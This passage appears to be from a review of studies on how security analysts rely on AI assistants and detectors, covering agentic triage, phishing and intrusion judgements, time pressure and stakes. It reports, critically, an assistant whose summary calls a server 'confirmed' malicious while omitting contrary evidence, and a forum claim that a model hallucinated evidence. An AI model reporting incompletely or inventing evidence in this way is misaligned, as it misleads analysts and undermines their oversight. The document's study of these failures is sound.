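*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes one such investigation in a university SOC. An alert linked a computer on the network to an outside server used by known malware. The assistant searched the network logs for the connection and looked up the server's name and address on VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of many antivirus engines. It then traced the internal address, the device and the device's owner through three more systems. In its report, the assistant concluded that the device was probably compromised and recommended isolating it.

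On VirusTotal, 17 of 95 engines had flagged the server's name, but none had flagged its address. The summary in the published report gives the 17 detections and calls the server "confirmed" as malicious, but doesn't mention that no engine had flagged the address. That omission may be harmless, since attackers can move to an address that nobody has flagged yet, and the report had the raw results attached. But an analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to check them.

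In another ticket, the assistant skipped a check that would have changed its verdict. The alert was for a possible SQL injection (an attack that hides database commands in a web request) disguised with a function called REVERSE. The assistant relied on the alert's label and on VirusTotal, concluded that the traffic was malicious, and recommended isolating the machine. The analyst told it to check the traffic itself. The request was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the assistant changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. Even if all the evidence in the first report was accurate, the analyst had to know which record was missing and ask for it to catch the mistake. The instructions published with the paper tell the assistant to inspect such traffic and not to rely too heavily on VirusTotal, though the researchers may have added that after the mistake.

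What a report leaves out is also hard to interpret. Suppose half of all alerts like the failed login for "admin" come from intruders and half from scripts that still use a deleted account. Every deletion leaves a record. The assistant's report mentions none, but it would look the same whether the assistant found no record or never searched for one. If the assistant always searches and reports what it finds, the alert must come from an intruder. If it searches only half the time, the chance of an intruder is 67%, and if it never searches, 50%.

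An analyst who reads only the report has no independent evidence, so they contribute more by opening a record that the assistant didn't.

### Phishing emails and network traffic

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested people with real language models on two security tasks. In the first, 34 people from varied backgrounds judged six emails, half of them phishing attempts. They judged three alone and three while questioning an assistant running on Llama2-7B. In the second, 24 cybersecurity students and researchers, none of them professional analysts, judged four samples of network traffic, half of which were intrusions. They judged two alone and then two with GPT-4.

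| Task | Measure | Person alone | Assistant alone | Person with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Hit rate | 91% | 100% | 94% |
| Phishing | Predictive value | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Intrusion | Hit rate | 59% | 50% | 75% |
| Intrusion | Predictive value | 73% | 100% | 78% |

People did better with the assistant than without it on every measure. They also had higher F1 scores, which combine hit rate and predictive value, than the assistant alone (0.84 vs. 0.75 on phishing and 0.77 vs. 0.67 on intrusions). This is weak evidence of synergy because the assistants' own scores seem to rest on only six emails and four traffic samples. The phishing assistant's hit rate of 100% and predictive value of 60% would be consistent with flagging all three phishing emails and two of the three legitimate ones. A single different answer would change both its score and the comparison.

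The human results are uncertain too. The published percentages for intrusions are consistent with participants catching 18 of 24 with the assistant and 24 of 41 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practice may also have helped, because everyone did the intrusion task unaided first. In the phishing task, the researchers randomised the order.

Participants switched from a wrong answer to the assistant's right one 14 times in each task. They kept a wrong answer despite right advice eight times on phishing and six times on intrusions, so their relative AI reliance was 64% and 70%. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice three times on phishing and five times on intrusions. Relative self-reliance can't be calculated because the paper doesn't report how often they resisted wrong advice. However, only 13% of GPT-4's responses on intrusions were wrong. If it gave about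 one response per case, six or seven were wrong, and the five harmful switches would account for most of them.

In the phishing task, wording the verdict as definite made the odds that people followed the assistant almost five times as high. The assistant pointed to specific parts of the email in 98% of its responses, including most of the wrong ones, so people could not tell which verdicts to accept by whether it gave reasons. In the intrusion task, one participant kept their own answer after noticing that the assistant had called some traffic normal while listing values that looked suspicious. They could notice this only because the assistant had displayed evidence against its own conclusion.

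Tariq and colleagues argue that assistants can bridge gaps in expertise, but their study can't show how expertise changes the results. It included no professional analysts for comparison. Of its two groups, the one with more technical knowledge gained more from its assistant, but it also had the harder task and a stronger model.

### What SOC staff use assistants for

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a security monitoring company, sent to GPT-4 at work between May 2023 and March 2024. More than half of the analysts were in Tier 1. The analysts mostly asked the model to explain commands and other raw data, or to help with their writing, usually in exchanges of one to three queries.

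Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to make sense of evidence and keep important decisions for themselves. But the analysts had little opportunity to hand them over to it. The model had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Because they chose what to paste in, they also knew what information it lacked. They would lose that knowledge with an assistant that runs its own searches. The analysts were volunteers, and a few of them wrote a large share of the queries. The study focused on their questions, so it doesn't show whether the answers were right or changed any decisions.

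*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 892 posts about language models from three security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. An April preprint and an August conference paper report the same study, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Of the 325 posts that mentioned a use, 139 discussed triage and incident response, more than any other use. People already using the tools described more modest work. According to the preprint, 28% of the uses in their posts were writing scripts and searches, 26% were reports and documentation, and 18% were triage and response.

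Opinions were favourable on speed (54 posts to 10) and unfavourable on reliability (55 to 3). Only five posts described assistants that handled whole classes of work with hardly any human involvement. One practitioner complained that a model would reach a wrong conclusion and "hallucinate evidence to prove it". Invented evidence is easier to catch than missing evidence, because the analyst can look for the log entry and find it doesn't exist. Nobody can verify who the posters were, and Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than most practitioners.

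### How much time assistants save

One self-described senior analyst in Nath and colleagues' sample wrote that an assistant had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The analyst's team reviewed the assistant's work before acting, but it's unclear from the post whether the two minutes included that review. Another poster wrote that their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its assistant as dealing with incidents. These are two people's accounts, and neither person provided measurements.

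Banstola and colleagues timed two of their own team, working as entry-level analysts, as they handled eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the assistant. They report an average time saving of about 40%. Adding up the times in their table gives 36%, and the saving depends heavily on which method came first.

| Order | Tickets | Total time by hand | Total time with assistant | Saving |
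|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first | 4 | 63 min 34 s | 27 min 45 s | 56% |
| Assistant first | 4 | 41 min 34 s | 39 min 56 s | 4% |

Someone handling a ticket for the second time already knows the answer, so the method used second has an advantage. First attempts, which avoid this problem, averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant, or 37% less, but the two averages come from different sets of four tickets. The researchers had also built the assistant, so they knew how to use it and had an interest in the result, as they acknowledge. On one ticket, decoding the network traffic by hand took most of the time, and the assistant couldn't help with that.

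*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a field report by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues from the same workshop, describes six months in a company's SOC. Two graduate students worked alongside the analysts and built tools with them for writing log searches, finding the causes of incidents and tracking computers that had stopped reporting. Analysts said the tools saved meaningful time, partly because better searches meant fewer messages to users and less waiting for replies, but the report has no timings to confirm this. A month after the students left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use.

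Neither field report compares the accuracy of decisions made with and without the assistant. An analyst can save a lot of time by accepting the assistant's report without opening any records, so a SOC needs to measure errors on the same tickets that it times.

### Four models and one attack

Some assistants divide the work among several calls to a language model. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, built one with three stages:

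1. An investigator receives the alert and an overview of the network logs. It picks up to four ready-made searches, may add one of its own, and chooses words to look for in the text logs.
2. A summariser condenses the alert, the overview and the search results.
3. A judge, which sees only the summary, answers "malicious", "benign", "uncertain" or "requires further investigation". The last answer sends the case back to the investigator, but only once.

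Like an analyst who reads only the report, the judge cannot tell from the summary whether the summariser left out the decisive entry.

The researchers used public logs of an attack on a web server, in which the attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with 30 minutes of logs from either the attack or a quiet period. They tested four small, cheap models: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. According to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, none recognised the attack without the three-stage procedure. With it, they recognised the attack in 93% of runs on average, and GPT-5-mini did so in all 100.

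Without the procedure, the models received the alert and a summary of the logs, but the summary didn't show them enough to identify the attack. At least part of the improvement therefore came from giving the models access to the evidence. To find out how much the fixed stages contributed, the researchers would need to give a model the same search tools and let it decide how to use them. Every run used the same attack, so the 93% measures how consistently the models recognised one attack they were able to recognise, not their hit rate across different attacks.

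GPT-5-mini always called the attack malicious and always answered "uncertain" for the quiet period. This would save no checks if a person had to review every uncertain case, but if the pattern held for other alerts, a SOC could review the malicious cases before the uncertain ones. One attack and one quiet period are far too few to tell whether the pattern would hold.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

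An assistant's verdict may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, a task far removed from professional detection work. Participants could always decline to answer, and only some had advice from an AI.

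The researchers chose questions that a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants could consult the model live. In the second, they could request advice and saw one of several wrong answers generated in advance. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without their asking.

The second row for each experiment in the table comes from groups who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

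| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment and penalty | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment and penalty | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

In the other three experiments, "I don't know" answers fell from 35–44% to 1–6% when mistakes carried no penalty. Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence, which rose from an average of 30 without AI to 76 with it.

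With the penalty, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants with AI were right far less than half the time but still declined very few questions. The penalty made them consult the AI a little less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3, and their accuracy improved.

The researchers selected questions that the model fails, so these figures don't show how much AI advice harms accuracy in general. They also tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often got most of the questions right, although all three failed on the hardest ones.

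Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following advice that was usually wrong can't have been sensible delegation. That is true in hindsight, but participants had no obvious way to know that the questions were unusual. Someone who has found such assistants mostly right has some reason to follow one on a question about a film. Analysts have the advantage that they can open the logs. But a fluent verdict may make "there isn't enough evidence" seem less of an option, even when the analyst has a button for it.

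### What the assistant should deliver

A useful report gives the analyst what they need to dispute its verdict. The table lists four things that would help, each with an example from the failed login and evidence from the studies above.

| What the assistant delivers | Example | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| A link from each claim to its log entry | "Tried 14 other machines" opens the 14 entries | Not compared with a report that lacks links |
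| Evidence against the conclusion | "A scheduled script used this account every day until yesterday" | No |
| A list of what it did not examine | "Account deletions: not searched" | No |
| A verdict of insufficient evidence | "Cannot tell an intruder from a script without the deletion records" | On one attack and one quiet period, without analysts |

Links can't reveal an omission, because the missing record has no claim attached to it. A list of unexamined records can, but software should compile it rather than the model, since a model that fails to search for a record may also leave it off the list. Banstola and colleagues' system already logs every search the assistant makes. A SOC could write a checklist of records for each type of alert, compare it with that log, and display whatever is missing. The list should include searches that failed or covered too short a period, because analysts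 may otherwise find an empty result reassuring.

When an assistant gives a verdict of insufficient evidence, it should name the record that would settle the question, so that the analyst knows what to check next. Some of Tariq and colleagues' participants found vague answers unhelpful, and one said the advice amounted to "it might be or it might not be". The SOC should also track how often the assistant gives this verdict for each type of alert, because an assistant that always gives it, as GPT-5-mini did for the quiet period, leaves all the work to the analyst.

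A team can test these features on closed cases with known answers. It hides the decisive record from the assistant, then gives analysts the resulting reports with or without the list of unexamined records. If the list raises the share of analysts who ask for the missing record from 20% to 50%, about 40 judgements of these incomplete reports with the list and about 40 without should be enough to detect the difference. The test should also include complete reports, to show whether the list leads analysts to look for records they don't need.

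## Working under time pressure

At a 1% base rate, the detector in the earlier example raised 590 alerts. One analyst clearing them all in an eight-hour shift, without breaks, would have an average of 49 seconds for each. If the analyst spends three minutes writing up and escalating each of the 95 real alerts, only 24 seconds remain for each false one.

If the team adds an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read, reading all 590 takes more than three hours and leaves 29 seconds per alert for everything else. An analyst who still wants 49 seconds to investigate needs 69 seconds per alert and ends the shift with about 170 unopened. About 28 of those will be real if the analyst works in order of arrival, or about seven at most if the analyst works from the highest score down. Showing explanations only for the 126 strongest alerts takes 42 minutes of reading and leaves nearly 45 seconds for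 each alert in the queue. An explanation saves time overall only if it shortens investigation by more than 20 seconds on average.

### What haste does to a decision

An analyst in a hurry may gather less evidence, for example by not opening a log or by stopping a bag search early. This lowers their d′ whether or not they have a detector. In a visual search, misses should rise more than false alarms, because people can stop as soon as they find a weapon but have to search the whole bag to be sure there isn't one.

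Analysts under time pressure can also use the detector's answer as a shortcut. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that demanding conditions leave people less capacity to decide whether to rely on a machine, so they decide by intuition. If time pressure has this effect, we would expect people to agree with the detector more often, whether it is right or wrong, and to speed up most when its answer is on the screen from the start.

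Consulting a detector takes time, so a hurried analyst may act on a first impression and leave the advice unread. Agreement with the detector should then fall, most of all when the explanation is long or the advice arrives after the analyst has already decided.

Relying more on the detector under pressure can be the right choice. In the earlier example of combining two judgements, the analyst had a d′ of 1.5 and was right 77% of the time alone, while the detector was right 93% of the time. Suppose haste cuts the analyst's d′ to 1, which lowers their accuracy alone to 69%. Because their evidence is weaker, the two ideal criteria move further apart, from ±1.72 to ±2.59. An ideal analyst would then overrule about one false alert in 50, instead of about one in six, and the pair's accuracy would fall only from 93.5% to 93%. If the detector were right only 60% of the time, however, always deferring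 to it would be a mistake, because even the hurried analyst is right more often.

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated drone task in which participants looked for targets with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their joint performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

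Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, summarise another 2009 experiment, by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under pressure tended to follow it and matched or beat its performance. Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the search was and found that this benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find, as the calculation would predict, since a person who can easily see the target has less to gain from deferring.

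Time pressure seems to have eliminated underreliance in these experiments, but that is a poor reason to rush analysts, because an organisation that wants every verdict followed could act on the verdicts without human review.

### Searching less of the image

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much evidence people gathered. Forty-five novices looked for a gun or knife in X-ray images of luggage. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, and participants used the mouse to move a window that uncovered only a small part at a time. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other 10. On half the images, participants first saw a verdict from a simulated aid that was right 85% of the time.

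The 5-second group was right on 83.7% of images and the 10-second group on 90.4%. Discriminability was 1.96 with 5 seconds and 2.81 with 10. The 5-second group's miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher, but its false-alarm rate was only 4 points higher. This group moved the window faster but uncovered less of the harmless bags before clearing them, as expected if time pressure reduces the evidence people gather. The experiment may have exaggerated their misses, though, because participants knew that running out of time would count as answering "no threat", whereas an airport can let a screener hold a bag that needs a longer look.

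The 5-second group was also 4.8 points more accurate when a weapon was in the part of the image where weapons appeared most often. The 10-second group showed no such difference. Looking first in the most likely place is sensible, but a smuggler could exploit the habit by hiding a weapon elsewhere.

Participants in the 5-second group showed no sign of depending more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues note that people working alone were more accurate than the aid, so they had little reason to defer to it. This explains the 10-second group's behaviour better than the 5-second group's. The aid's discriminability was 2.59, well above the 5-second group's average of 1.96, so that group probably should have given the aid more weight.

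An experiment with faces shows why counting changed answers can be misleading. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recruited 129 members of the public online in the United States. Participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again without seeing the faces. Neither answer had a time limit. The first column of results below is calculated from the published averages.

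| Viewing time | Right at first | Right after the system's verdict | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system offset some of the effect of haste. The accuracy gap between the shortest and longest viewing times was 4.8 points before people saw the verdict and 2.2 after. People changed their answers significantly more often after 2 seconds of viewing than after 10. However, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, people who make more mistakes disagree with an accurate system more often and so have more chances to change. The number of disagreements is roughly the number of first-answer errors, and dividing the changes by those errors gives 48%, 49% and 46% for the three viewing times. People therefore seem to have been about equally willing to defer when they disagreed with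 the system, but to have disagreed more often when hurried.

Time pressure did not make participants significantly more likely to accept the system's mistakes, but the system made only two mistakes in each condition. On the pairs it got wrong, seeing its verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44% relative to its initial level after a 2-second view, and by 31% after a 10-second view. An experiment with more system errors could show whether that difference is real.

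### Pathologists with a countdown

One research group tested time pressure on professionals using a real AI model and reported the experiment in three papers. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this percentage because some genetic tests require a minimum amount of tumour DNA. More than half of the participants had over 15 years' experience.

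Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with the model's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended. The second round produced 560 assessments, half of them under time pressure.

The researchers calculated reliance on the model's advice as

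reliance = change from first estimate / (change from first estimate + remaining distance from the advice)

Both distances ignore direction. A score of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the model's. Mean reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically reliable difference (t(27) = −2.80, p = 0.005 one-tailed, p < 0.01 two-tailed). Average confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, so asking participants how confident they felt would not have revealed the difference in reliance.

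However, the measure gives a positive score even when a pathologist moves away from the model's advice. For example, a pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the model's estimate of 60%, and then changes to 30% scores 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, so random variation could account for part of the rise from 0.49 to 0.55.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the data with a statistical model that takes direction into account. The advice again had more weight under time pressure, though still slightly less than participants' own first estimates. This analysis is better, but the same problem can still affect it. If haste makes the first estimates a less precise record of what pathologists thought, the statistical model will tend to give those estimates too little weight and the advice too much. Having participants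 repeat some estimates without advice would show how much their answers vary anyway. The researchers also analysed the reliance scores themselves and found that participants relied less on the AI model if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, measured how often participants abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test.

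These errors were larger under time pressure, with final estimates 27.8 percentage points from the truth on average, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. But each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference in severity could easily be due to chance.

At the 25% threshold, the model's advice led participants to correct 29 wrong answers but give up 38 right ones. The advice therefore brought no net benefit at that threshold, even though it significantly reduced the average error overall. A laboratory that uses the estimate to decide whether to run a test should check results at its own threshold as well as the average error.

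### Whether the analyst answers first

The main design choice under time pressure is whether analysts see the detector's verdict before or after giving their own. Forcing steps make people think about a case before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their answer first or by hiding the advice until they request it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, credit Buçinca and colleagues (2021) with introducing such steps to reduce overreliance on AI. In the 2021 work, asking for an answer first reduced overreliance, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

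Swaroop and colleagues tested the order of judgement with and without time pressure, using laypeople recruited online and a simulated AI. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for an imaginary alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best medicine 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules on the screen.

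In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to solve as many puzzles as they could. Those under time pressure saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and another 20 seconds to revise an answer after seeing the AI's advice, but they could take longer. Overreliance here is the share of the AI's second-best or wrong recommendations that participants gave as their own final answer.

| When advice appeared | Timer | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
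|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Never | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Before the person's answer | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Before the person's answer | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After the person's answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After the person's answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without the timer, the order made no significant difference to any of the three measures. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle and overrelied on it significantly more, but their scores were not significantly lower. Their greater speed and overreliance suggest that they used the advice as a shortcut.

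Their scores held up partly because the AI gave the best answer most of the time, and half of its other recommendations earned half marks. By contrast, an analyst who accepts a detector's wrong "harmless" verdict misses the intrusion entirely.

At these speeds, hurried people who saw the advice first would solve about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score 21.7 points, while those who answered first would solve about 22 and score 16.6. The first group would lose more points to imperfect answers, 7.6 compared with 5.2. Showing advice first is therefore attractive when the main danger is leaving cases unopened, but if wrong decisions are the greater danger, there is a case for asking for the analyst's answer first.

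An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Among people who saw advice first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues think people kept hurrying after the timer disappeared. Practice could also explain why they were faster in later blocks.

Overreliance was fairly stable within a person. In the main experiment, Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half, and the half a person fell into during the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten. The published statistics imply that about two-thirds of people stayed in the same half, compared with 50% by chance. This pattern is useful for describing a group but is a weak basis for labelling an individual. Personality questionnaires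 did not reliably predict who would overrely.

In the earlier experiment, behaviour in the first block predicted later overreliance only when that block had a timer. The result for the block without a timer comes from only 41 people. Still, a team that wants to know how analysts will treat a detector during a busy shift should test them at that pace.

Showing advice after people inspect an image can also help performance. Rieger and Manzey (2022) ran two luggage-screening experiments with 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Rosbach and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that reliance can fall under time pressure. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit harmed performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only people working without the aid. Most pairs of person and aid still did worse than the aid alone.

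The puzzle and luggage results may differ because answering before seeing the advice took extra time only in the puzzles. In the luggage task, everyone had the same time to inspect an image, so judging it first didn't shorten the search. In the puzzles, people spent time working out an answer that they could otherwise have saved. Asking for the analyst's answer first may therefore add little time at a checkpoint where the belt sets the pace, but slow down an analyst working through a queue. Swaroop and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people took about as long whether or not they answered before seeing the advice, so a team should measure the added time on its own task.

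People also need time to consider the advice once they receive it. Cao and colleagues (2023), whose experiments Swaroop and colleagues summarise, separately varied the time people had to give a first answer and the time they had to revise it. Shortening the first period did not consistently increase reliance, but shortening the second usually reduced it. We would expect this if hurried people leave advice unread. A workflow that demands an answer and then shows the detector's verdict for only a few seconds could have most of the drawbacks of a forcing step and little of the detector's benefit.

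### Where to spend a forcing step

If a forcing step takes 14 seconds, as it did in the timed puzzles, using it on all 590 alerts takes 2 hours and 18 minutes. Using it on only the 126 strongest takes 29 minutes. But the strongest alerts may not be the best place to use it, because a forcing step helps when the detector is wrong, the analyst would otherwise follow the detector, and the analyst's own judgement is better.

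The earlier SOC detector was right on 95% of suspicious emails and 60% of unusual logins. Suppose a forcing step stops the analyst from accepting 15 of every 100 wrong verdicts, the difference in overreliance between the two timed puzzle groups.

| Type of alert | Detector wrong | Alerts per error prevented | Time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious email | 5% | 133 | 31 minutes |
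| Unusual login | 40% | 17 | 4 minutes |

The step is about eight times as productive on logins as on emails. The real difference may be larger, because the calculation leaves out correct verdicts that the step leads analysts to reject, and emails have more correct verdicts to reject. A missed intrusion by email might still be expensive enough to justify 31 minutes. If analysts cannot judge a type of alert better than the detector, asking them to answer first just adds 14 seconds.

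A team could also vary by person whether advice comes before or after their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues explored this with participants under time pressure, who received a random mix of no advice, advice before answering and advice after an initial answer. On hard puzzles, the more overreliant half scored 55% when advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The order made no difference to their scores on easy puzzles. The less overreliant half scored about the same on hard puzzles in either order, but were faster when advice came first. Each half had only about 23 people, and the researchers designed this analysis after the main tests, so the idea needs a trial before teams use it to assign workflows.

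If the software uses a forcing step, asking for analysts' own answer first, only when the detector is unsure, analysts will learn that an immediate verdict means the detector is confident, and may look less closely. Mixing workflows can also increase overreliance. In the puzzles without a timer, people who saw advice first only some of the time overrelied on it more than people who always saw it first. Swaroop and colleagues found no such effect under time pressure. Adding the forcing step to a random sample of cases where the detector is confident would make an immediate verdict a weaker sign of confidence, and would give the team some unaided judgements to compare with the detector's.

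In the MASAI trial, radiologists first looked at high-scoring examinations without the AI's marks, which was a mild form of selective forcing. This applied to about 23% of examinations in the interim data. It was weaker than asking for their answer first, because they already knew the score and did not have to record a verdict before seeing the marks.

### From seconds to shifts

Most of these experiments set a time limit for each case, from 2 seconds for a pair of faces to 60 seconds for a puzzle. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' real deadlines come from the volume of specimens. Border control is closer to the experiments, since Hua and colleagues mention reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. A Tier 1 analyst, though, can close one alert in ten seconds, spend ten minutes on another and leave a third unopened, so time pressure may affect which alerts they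 investigate as much as how well they judge each one.

An analyst who spends two minutes per alert can open 240 of the 590 in a shift. If they start with the highest scores, those 240 should include at least 81 of the 95 real threats. Opening all 590 for 49 seconds each finds more threats only if analysts catch at least 85% as many in 49 seconds as they would in two minutes on the same alerts. In Rieger and colleagues' luggage task, participants given half the time still made about 90% as many hits, so opening all 590 isn't obviously worse. That task is too different to apply its figure to a SOC, but a team can test its own analysts under both time limits on closed alerts with known answers.

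Attackers impose a separate deadline, and whether analysts meet it depends on how long an alert waits before anyone opens it. Matt Bromiley, the SANS instructor, told Help Net Security about an intruder who went from exploring a network to moving between its machines within minutes. That step usually takes long enough for defenders to respond. If each alert takes 49 seconds, one behind 100 others waits 81 minutes. Saving ten seconds on every alert would shorten the wait by only 17 minutes, while moving the urgent alert to the front would eliminate the wait. Sorting the queue well is therefore a better response to fast attackers than hurrying every decision.

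People judge less well alone when they are hurried, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to real shifts. It appeared in experiments with luggage, faces and tissue images, and it has a simple cause that also exists at work. A good detector can probably offset part of that loss if analysts have time to read its verdict. The effect of time pressure on reliance is much harder to predict, because reliance rose in some experiments, fell in others and stayed the same in the luggage task with the mouse-controlled window.

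Short sessions also can't show how people behave after hours of work. Rieger and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, and Swaroop and colleagues' participants spent 20 minutes on the puzzles. Neither group faced a growing queue or had to return to unfinished cases the next day. A SOC can start to fill this gap by comparing busy and quiet hours within the same type of alert, since the mix of alerts may also change when the queue grows. It should measure how long analysts spend, how often they overrule the detector, and how often they are right to do so, using a random sample that someone investigates fully. If analysts overrule the detector less in busy hours but make no more mistakes, they may be adjusting sensibly to having less evidence of their own.

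## Deciding when an error is costly

A Tier 1 analyst who wrongly closes an alert may lose a bonus, have to explain the decision to an inquiry six months later, or let an intruder shut down a hospital. People call all three outcomes "high stakes", but each gives the analyst a different reason to change their behavior. Experiments usually vary only one of them, so a result about bonuses is weak evidence about inquiries.

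### Harm, personal cost and accountability

The table sets out what each kind of stake might change if analysts respond to it sensibly.

| What is at stake | Effort | Criterion | Reliance on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done by the error | More time per case is worthwhile | Should shift to make the more harmful error rarer | Should fall if the detector's criterion assumes different costs |
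| The price the analyst pays | Rises if the analyst expects effort to pay off | Shifts only if one error costs the analyst more than the other | Moves towards whichever of the two the analyst thinks is more often right |
| Having to justify the decision | Rises, but some of it goes into records and reasons | Shifts to make the less excusable error rarer | Rises if "the detector said so" is an accepted excuse |

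Under the cost rule given earlier, the more harm a miss would do, the lower the probability at which an alert is worth checking. But analysts can take that harm into account only if they know about it, and someone who triages alerts for a monitoring company may never learn how much harm a miss did to the client.

If a manager docks an analyst's pay by the same amount for a miss and a false alarm, the analyst should still choose whichever answer is more likely, however large the amount. The penalty is a reason to try harder, but not to change how much evidence is needed to raise an alarm.

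### Money at stake on hotel reviews

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* describes an experiment on what a person loses by making an error. 302 laypeople recruited online in the United States judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered alone, saw a real text classifier's verdict, and answered again. The classifier had been right on 86% of its test reviews, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Participants didn't know its accuracy and got no feedback after two practice reviews.

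Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes, in random order. The basic scheme paid 50 cents for each right answer. The loss scheme also took away 80 cents for each wrong one. The timed scheme paid 50 cents only for a right answer given within 30 seconds. A third saw no explanation of the classifier's verdict, a third saw highlighted words, and a third saw a short reason written by ChatGPT in January 2025.

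| Scheme | Right at first | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52% | 55% |
| Loss | 54% | 55% |
| Timed | 51% | 52% |

The appendix lists these same figures for all three explanation groups, but according to the main text, ChatGPT's reasons raised accuracy significantly. Either the appendix or the main text is wrong.

Under the loss scheme, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but did not use the advice any better. Among those who saw ChatGPT's reasons, relative AI reliance fell by 5% and relative self-reliance by 8%. Self-reliance also fell, by 6%, among those who saw no explanation. With highlighted words, AI reliance rose and self-reliance stayed about the same. Only the 8% fall was statistically significant. Each person saw four wrong verdicts per scheme and was right at first on about half of them, so they had about two chances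 each to show self-reliance.

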